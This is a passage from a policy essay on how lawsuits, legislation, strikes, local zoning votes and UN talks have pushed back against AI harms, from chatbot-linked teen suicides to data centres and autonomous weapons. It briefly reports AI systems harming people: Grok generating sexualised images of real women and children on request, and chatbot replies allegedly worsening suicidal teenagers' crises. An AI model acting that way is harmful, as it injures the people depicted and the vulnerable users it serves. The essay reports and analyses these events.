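OpenAI moved faster, publishing a post about helping people "when they need it most" on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage*). It promised parental controls on 2 September and released them on 29 September. Parents could link their accounts to their teenagers', set hours when the service was off, and limit sensitive content. OpenAI also said it would try to alert parents to signs of acute distress. Quartz reports that a small team would review these cases first, and that OpenAI expected some false alarms.

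No court had ruled in those five weeks, so a judge's order cannot explain how quickly OpenAI acted. But OpenAI's lawyers could already estimate the damages, and most people learned of Adam Raine through the same lawsuit, so the effects of legal risk and public attention are hard to separate. The choice of remedy suggests that public attention mattered. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) notes that the suit followed a string of reports about heavy chatbot users coming to harm. Adults can sue too, so a company worried only about damages would have had little reason to build its most prominent measure around parents. Parental controls responded to the story the public had heard, about a boy whose family did not know what was happening.

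They also cost OpenAI almost no revenue (F in the concession rule), so even modest pressure would have been enough. The concession has lasted, and in August 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards. Google abandoned its weapons pledge when a large customer wanted a product the pledge ruled out, but no comparable buyer is asking OpenAI for a less protected chatbot for children.

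### From break reminders to banned features

Legislators don't risk paying damages if they reject a bill, so their votes are a better test of the moral framing's influence. California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, dates from 30 January 2025, according to *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. That was three months after Garcia sued and seven months before the Raines did. Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. After Adam Raine's death, its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, wrote to every member of the legislature, and in September it passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, gives both families' stories as reasons for the bill.

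On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the operator could rule out certain foreseeable harms. He feared that the stricter bill would amount to a ban on minors using such products. Both bills drew on the same deaths and made the same moral claim, but the vetoed one would have burdened companies more.

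The rules became much stricter within a year. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed another law on 28 October. The three laws compare as follows.

| Law | Main rules start | Who counts as a child | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | January 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | Disclose that the user is talking to AI; remind minors every three hours to take a break; take reasonable measures against sexual content; keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm for all users |
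| Adam's Law (California) | July 2027 | Everyone, unless the operator has determined their age | Assess risks before release; submit to independent audits; switch off lasting memory by default; in a suicide crisis, notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line |
| New York's law | January 2027 | Users under 18, with age checks | Remove 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including claims to be a real person with emotions, flattery, sexual material and encouragement of secrecy |

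People harmed because a company broke SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. In New York, the attorney general can sue, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Its spokesman said the company wanted policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". Baron and Diermeier's model predicts such support from a company that has already conceded. Meta behaved similarly in August 2026, when it agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement and quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones.

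The Meta settlement also shows how large G can become when states sue as well as families. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and that the company misled adults about its safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. Florida had sued in June. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although legislators from both parties have voted for chatbot bills elsewhere.

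Congress has heard from the same parents but done less. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June 2026, and a Senate committee advanced four of its own on 5 August, including rules on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The committee unanimously approved one of the Senate bills, the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Almost all legislators agree that children need protection, but the two chambers still have to settle on one text.

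### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into nude images. One of the girls, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, and her mother, Dorota, began campaigning for a law. That month a classmate did the same to Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and her family spent months trying to get the images off Snapchat. The staff of her senator, Ted Cruz, a Republican, got them removed. In June 2024 Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act.

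Victims' families, child-safety groups, Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Snap all supported the Take It Down Act. Melania Trump, the president's wife, invited victims to an event at the Capitol in March 2025. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this requirement. The large platforms already removed such images under their own rules, which helps explain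 why they accepted the requirement. The Act puts no duty on the companies that make the image generators.

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok published the results as replies. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

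On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation in its replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The order of events suggests that X made the first, weaker concession because of moral outrage and the stronger one because it risked losing access to whole countries. The effects of these two pressures are hard to separate completely, because regulators were themselves responding to the outrage.

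After the Grok scandal, the European Union banned "nudification" apps by adding to an AI Act amendment it was already preparing, mainly to give companies more time to comply. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that are meant to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not offer general image generators without reasonable safeguards against such images, and nobody may use AI to create them. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. People harmed by a hiring algorithm seldom know that it harmed them, and so far none has become a prominent campaigner, as Francesca Mani did against sexual deepfakes.

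American legislators have continued to pursue narrower measures. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting victims sue the people who make sexual deepfakes of them. In June its judiciary committee advanced a bill that would require platforms to remove unauthorised AI replicas of a person, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### The vote on state AI laws, and what followed

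Most of the chatbot laws come from states, and Congress nearly blocked such laws in 2025. That May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Cruz, who had sponsored the Take It Down Act, led the effort in the Senate.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, backed by country musicians, to stop AI from copying artists' voices without consent. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios (2025) reported. Critics warned that a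 company could use this phrase to challenge almost any child-safety law.

A coalition of more than 130 organisations, including children's online safety groups, opposed the compromise, and parents whose children had died as a result of online harms asked senators to remove the provision. Blackburn dropped the deal within a day. Tech Policy Press quotes her as saying the deal could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

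The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, which had looked likely to survive only hours earlier, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban*. Once Blackburn withdrew, Cruz himself urged senators to remove it, and most of them had no reason to defend a measure that was going to fail. The opponents also extended beyond child-safety and artists' groups. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* lists 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the result a "monumental win" for them, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Still, children and artists were the groups Cruz tried to satisfy with exemptions,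 and Blackburn gave their protection as her reason for withdrawing. Cruz blamed "outside interests", and PBS reports that he listed China among those who hated the moratorium.

The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also called for proposals for a national law that would not override state protections for children. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

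The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The pressure may have worked anyway, since Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

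The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would not affect protections for minors. In November Trahan proposed that it also spare any state law stricter than the federal one, and Democrats take over the House in January 2027. Each of these attempts to override state laws has exempted protections for children, at least on paper. State laws on the most capable models are not exempt, because they impose the duties that the bill would take from the states.

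### Objections

A single death cannot show how often a product kills. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users resembled everyone else, about

900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000

of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect at all. Some would have spoken to it beforehand. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that cases like Adam Raine's make people think such deaths are more common than they may be. They nevertheless recommend that campaigners use stories of this kind "regardless of how common they may be", which ought to trouble anyone who wants the public to judge risks accurately.

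The best reply is that the families' case does not depend on a rate. They allege that particular chatbot messages made matters worse, and a court can read those messages. The large numbers are also a reason for concern. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, so it matters a great deal how the chatbot answers them. The objection is even weaker for deepfakes, since a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection group, found that about one young person in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

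Another complaint is that legislators are acting too hastily. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned of a "moral panic" in which legislators copy rules that had already failed on social media. Ambrose, who works at a think tank partly funded by technology companies, would prefer transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. SB 243 comes close to this approach. New York's law is more open to the criticism because it bans flattery and much else in broad terms. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

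Companies can be hasty too. Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days' notice. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had supported SB 243, warned that teenagers who lost an AI companion too suddenly might be at risk of self-harm, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. A company that wants to end bad publicity quickly may choose a drastic remedy without first trying a gentler one.

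Protecting children online also affects adults, because companies have to find out who is a child. Under Adam's Law, an operator must determine each user's age or treat everyone as a minor. Phones and app stores will send most apps the user's age bracket. On the web, companies will probably have to use stronger methods, and California's draft rules accept facial analysis or government identification but not a user's own word (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). People who discuss their health or sexuality with a chatbot may reasonably not want to show it their face first. New York requires companies to offer a method that needs no government identification and to delete the age data after checking. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but users still lose their anonymity during the check.

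Free-speech groups objected that the Take It Down Act would tend to make platforms delete lawful material, because it gives them 48 hours to decide, penalises them only for leaving things up, and does not penalise false requests. Trump told Congress that he would use the Act himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Supporters answer that it covers only intimate images, which a moderator can usually recognise, and that a victim cannot undo a week of circulation.

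The last objection, from the other side, is that such laws leave the product unchanged. Some child-protection groups opposed SB 243 before Newsom signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025). The law's reminder to take a break appears after three hours, while OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The reminder is meant for heavy users, who far exceed that average, but nothing suggests that a notice every three hours would have helped Adam Raine. The later laws do more, because their risk assessments and feature bans affect how companies design chatbots.

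Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the eight states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI models until the models are shown to be aligned with human values. A court that found OpenAI had misled parents could easily order it to change its warnings or its product for teenagers. It would be much harder for the court to explain how restricting self-improving models would address those parents' complaint.

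## Strikes and local votes: groups that can block a project

The families who sued chatbot companies needed a judge or a legislature to act for them, but a union can halt production by striking, and a town board can refuse the permit that a building needs. Google's staff could sign petitions and resign one by one, but no union could call them all out on strike. In most campaigns, managers have to guess their losses (S and C in the concession rule) and may guess too low, whereas during a strike they can see the losses in their accounts. A refused permit goes further, because the company can't lawfully build, however much profit it expects. Organisers still have to persuade people, but only their own members or a few local officials.

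### Writers and actors, 2023

The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days starting on 2 May 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November. Both unions wanted more money from streaming, and AI became one of the most prominent disputes.

The writers asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not treat its output as source material, and that nobody train it on members' work. The studios' bargaining group rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings about technology. The writers' moral claim was that a script is somebody's work and a machine cannot be its author. They also worried that, because rewriting pays less than an original draft, a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor script and hire a writer to repair it at the lower rate.

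The actors based their argument on consent. On the eve of their strike, the union's chief negotiator said studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and keep using the scans forever. The studios denied this and said their offer limited the use of a scan to the production that had hired the actor. Whichever side was right, the public needed no technical knowledge to object to a company owning the rights to someone's face.

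Most of this harm was still a forecast in 2023, when no studio had replaced its writers with a chatbot. Pi and colleagues found that unions and professional groups often contest AI before it has done any immediate harm, to protect labour standards. The Hollywood unions could act on a forecast because their contracts were expiring anyway and their members expected to be harmed themselves.

Under the writers' contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so it cannot reduce a writer's credit or fee. Studios must disclose when they give writers such text. They cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. The guild's only gain on AI training was a sentence reserving its right to argue that using members' scripts is unlawful.

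The actors' contract requires a performer's consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, before a producer makes or uses a digital replica. If the actor took part in making the replica, the producer pays for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. Producers who want a fully synthetic performer in a human role must notify the union and bargain with it. The writers ratified their deal with 99 percent in favour and the actors with 78 percent. Some actors complained that a producer could make consent a condition of the job, which beginners, unlike stars, usually can't refuse.

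The strikes cost the studios a great deal. Warner Bros. Discovery told investors that they would cut its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million. But the AI clauses cost the studios little, because chatbots could not yet write a usable script. The studios mostly gave up an option they might have used later. We therefore can't tell from the strikes what the unions could have won if AI had been the only issue, or if it had already been saving the studios money.

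The clauses have been most effective where they protect a particular person. In 2024 California extended the idea beyond union members by making vague replica clauses unenforceable for performers who had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for them. Video-game performers struck for almost eleven months, until June 2025, and won similar rules on consent. Disney's December 2025 deal licensing its characters to OpenAI excluded actors' faces and voices. Writers had no comparable protection against the use of their scripts for AI training, so in December 2024 their guild could only urge the studios, which own the scripts, to sue AI companies. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney the following June, but they did so to defend their own copyrights.

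A union contract also expires, unlike a law. The writers' contract ran to 1 May 2026 and the actors' to 30 June, and at each expiry the unions have to defend existing terms with whatever leverage they have at the time. Writers had less leverage in 2026 than in 2023. By their guild's count, television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season as studios made fewer shows, and a strike threatens an employer less when it is already cutting production.

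### How a town stops a data centre

AI models are trained and run in data centers, which are warehouses full of computers. A large data center can use as much electricity as a city. Developers often want cheap rural land, which local rules commonly reserve for farming. To build there, they must ask for rezoning. A planning commission usually holds hearings and advises an elected board, which decides. Where the land is already zoned for industry, a developer may be able to build "by right", meaning without a vote that opponents could win.

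Opponents of data centers complain mostly about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and lost green space, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes. Their moral complaint is about fairness and consent. One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the cost of new infrastructure "doesn't go to the developer" but to everyone who pays the utility. Developers have made the grievance worse by asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which some states have restricted in response.

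Peculiar, a small city in Missouri, shows how quickly a local vote can block a project. In 2024 Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data centre there. A group called "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" objected to its appearance, noise and effect on house prices. In August the city's aldermen sent the plan back to the planning commission, and in October the city removed data centres from its zoning code, which ended the project without requiring Diode's agreement.

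Officials who ignore opponents can lose their seats. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had backed an Amazon data centre. A few hundred votes can decide such elections, so a data centre only has to become an important issue in one town to affect the result.

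### What counts as stalled

News reports often say that more than 800 local groups in 49 states have stalled well over $200 billion of data center projects. These numbers come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, which sells AI-related research. Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The dollar total is the announced investment in both blocked and delayed projects.

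| Period | Value blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | At least $156 billion | 396 at year's end |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion (75 projects) | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion (45 projects) | 843 |

The 2025 total comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, which also gives it as $152 billion. The next row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the latest figures.

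Of the $64 billion in projects listed as "stalled" in the first report, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. A single Arizona project made up $14 billion of the blocked total. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and three months later announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. The tracker treats a new proposal at another site as a separate project, so an investment can count as blocked in one place and still go ahead in another. More than half of the delayed total was one Virginia project. The county had already approved its rezoning, but opponents were challenging the approval in court. Another Virginia project stayed on the list after winning its vote because it still needed power lines.

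A few giant projects move the totals a great deal. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* attributed $98 billion to the second quarter alone, almost two-thirds of the figure for the whole year. Data Center Watch warns that blaming only opposition is an oversimplification, since projects also stall over power supply, financing and demand. The growth in the number of groups is partly real, but the first count covered only 28 states.

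Campaigns stop far fewer projects outright than the headline totals suggest. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites a narrower count from another tracker, Relae, in which community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven of the 16 and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

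### Moratoriums

A moratorium here is an order to temporarily stop accepting or approving applications. According to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), most local moratoriums are pauses while officials write rules on noise, water and distance from homes. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to adopt one.

Some places now restrict data centers before any developer arrives. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached its neighbours, and Independence County, Arkansas, which has a moratorium through 2031 because water is short. Such bans are easy to pass because nobody local loses a project, as was the case with San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. They also give a developer less ground for complaint than a refusal of its own application.

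States have been slower. Legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions, according to the North Dakota Legislature. Maine's bill passed, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause for sites using more than 20 megawatts. Governor Hochul's office said the bill needed more work, and on 14 July she issued an executive order instead.

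Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. She has said this will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. It is the first statewide moratorium of its kind, but New York gave up little by adopting it because the state had not attracted the largest data centres, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Hochul can also withdraw the executive order on her own. In Texas, where far more is at stake, Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres pending an audit.

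The federal proposal is much broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, and she introduced the House version in June. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, made sure workers shared in the gains, and let affected communities reject a site. New centres could not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

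WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Its prospects have improved a little since Democrats won the House in November. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, is among those now urging a national moratorium. The Senate and President Trump, who has called the opposition a "China PR thing", remain obstacles.

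### The vote that Saline Township lost

Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of about 2,300 people, had the same power as Peculiar and used it in September 2025, when its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. Two days later the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. Michigan law forbids a township to ban a lawful land use entirely where people can show a need for it.

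The board voted in October to settle, though no judge had ruled that its vote to reject the project was illegal. The two sides filed a consent judgment, an agreement that binds them like a court order once a judge approves it. The judgment let the project go ahead five weeks after the board had rejected it. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the township received $4 million for preserving farmland, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for local fire services, along with other protections. These payments total $14 million, less than 0.1% of the project's reported $16 billion cost.

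The judge refused a request by a resident, Kathryn Haushalter, to join the case. Her lawyer told the television station WXYZ that the hearing dealt only with her right to take part, not with whether the settlement should stand. By April 2026, Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) was reporting major construction on the site, which is expected to draw more than a gigawatt, about a quarter of the local utility's peak capacity. The utility says other customers' rates will not rise. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objects that the public can't check this because the utility heavily redacted the power contracts.

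Oracle will run the centre for OpenAI. Pitcock (2025), an Oracle executive, wrote in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* that the project brought America "closer to winning the AI race". That counter-framing may have helped with state officials, but it was the lawsuit that made the township give way. The township could have kept fighting, but a small farming community would have struggled to afford it and might well have lost.

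Peculiar's total ban looks closer to exclusion than Saline's refusal of one site. The outcomes differed because Diode did not sue, while Related Digital, whose project was ten times as expensive, had more reason to. The strength of a local veto therefore depends on the town's willingness to defend it against a lawsuit. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), by Carbon Direct, a consultancy that advises developers, found that the communities likely to bear the heaviest environmental burdens were the least represented among those that won.

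### Electricity bills or AI?

Most of these residents are not campaigning against AI. Egan, writing for the energy-data firm Industrial Info Resources, compares them to people who opposed fracking, wind farms and transmission lines. The Hollywood unions did not oppose AI itself either, since their contracts allow its use under certain conditions. The federal bill does oppose AI, and its findings include both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" and a complaint about a Louisiana data centre's electricity use.

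The residents' motives help them win. Farmers and environmentalists can vote together against a substation without agreeing about anything else. In the first tracker report, 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans. A local board can also act on noise or water, which fall within its powers, but it would have much more trouble defending a refusal based on the danger of future AI models. The federal bill goes further, and both of its lead sponsors are on the left.

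But a developer could satisfy the neighbours by paying for batteries, recycling its cooling water, funding the fire service or moving to the next county, as Tract did in Arizona. The same models would still get trained. For someone who fears AI itself, blocking a site only delays development, and only if the company has no other site ready.

Delay may still be useful to someone worried about human extinction. A refused permit holds up a computing cluster for just as long if the board's concern was wells, and new grid connections are hard to get. But when New York finishes its study, it will be considering power, water and air. A developer who resolves those concerns can expect a permit, however dangerous the models it plans to train.

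## Banning a weapon before it is used: the campaign against autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have little leverage. They cannot halt a production as a union can, or refuse a permit as a town can. Armies do not need their labour or custom, and few people vote on weapons policy. In the United Nations (UN) talks on these weapons, any one government can prevent an agreement. The campaigners have relied mainly on stigma, hoping that if enough countries condemn a weapon, even armies that want it will hesitate to use it. When they began in 2013, the weapons they feared barely existed. No other campaign has tried for so long to win a law against an AI harm that was only a forecast at the start.

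### Who chooses the target

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the UN's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains that, in practice, nobody has to authorise each attack separately. For example, a drone that soldiers send over a forest to attack any tank it finds there is autonomous, but a drone whose pilot watches the video and decides when to strike is not, however far away the pilot sits.

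Many weapons fall between these two. Since the 1980s warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because sailors would react too slowly. In Ukraine some pilots choose a target and let software steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, in case jamming cuts the radio link.

Human involvement can also be minimal. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to list up to 37,000 suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it let AI identify militants and said that analysts checked each target.

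Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase popularised in 2013 by the British campaign group Article 36. Under this standard, a person must know how the weapon will behave and what surrounds the target, must have time to think and to call off the attack, and must answer for the result. If an officer approves a named target in 20 seconds, the weapon is not autonomous, because a person has intervened, but few campaigners would call that control meaningful. The Pentagon's policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the military to decide what is appropriate.

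### Wrong however accurate

The campaign's central claim is that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told governments in 2013 that "taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made the same argument in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions was "not something that you can fix with better technology".

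Defenders of the weapons reply that human soldiers behave badly. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a machine feels no fear or anger, seeks no revenge, and can hold its fire longer because it does not need to protect itself. He points to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. In 2018 the American delegation gave the UN talks a paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology, including more precise strikes. If these weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

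Campaigners object to autonomous weapons on practical and legal grounds as well as on principle. They doubt that software can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, or judge whether a military gain justifies the likely civilian deaths. Hinds adds that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

More accurate weapons could still kill more civilians if armies used them more often. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes a year with piloted drones and kills one civilian in every ten strikes, or 100 in total. If autonomous drones halved that rate but needed no pilots, the army might make 3,000 strikes and kill 150. Civilian deaths could instead fall if the extra strikes replaced artillery, which is usually less precise, so the effect depends on what the army would otherwise have done.

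Campaigners have a harder case to answer if the machines clearly kill fewer civilians overall. Anyone who still wants a ban then has to accept extra deaths for a principle, and the people who die might not agree. The principle also seems to rule out older weapons, since a landmine kills without anyone choosing the victim. Campaigners accept this for landmines, which several of them had earlier worked to ban. Since 2021, the ICRC has taken a narrower position. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest by time, place and type of target. This would still allow guns that shoot down missiles, and it is easier to defend than a rule against every machine that selects a target.

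### A letter and a film

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons before they were used. The following April a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. One of its founders was Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines.

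AI researchers joined the campaign with an argument that was mostly about the danger of an arms race rather than human dignity. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter that thousands of researchers eventually signed. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that because these weapons need no rare materials, armies would mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would soon get them through the black market. One signatory was Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory Google had bought the year before.

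To make this forecast vivid, the institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in November 2017 and showed it at the UN talks in Geneva. In the film, an executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill senators and students. The film drew millions of views online.

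Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, objected that the plot required governments to mass-produce such drones and let terrorists have them, and that cheap defences such as nets would stop them. Russell and colleagues replied that defences would not reliably keep up. The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both arguments. Small drones, used in very large numbers, have proved cheap and deadly, and both armies hang nets over roads to stop them, but people still pilot most of the drones.

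The film did not visibly change governments' positions. Five months after its release, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that 26 countries wanted a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiating any new law.

### Talks that any country can block

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as incendiary bombs and has 128 member countries. The members began the talks in 2014 and set up an expert group in 2016. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each country a veto.

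In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the drafting. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. Nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text defining the weapons, AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

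Campaigners have also used the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. Its disarmament committee, which includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

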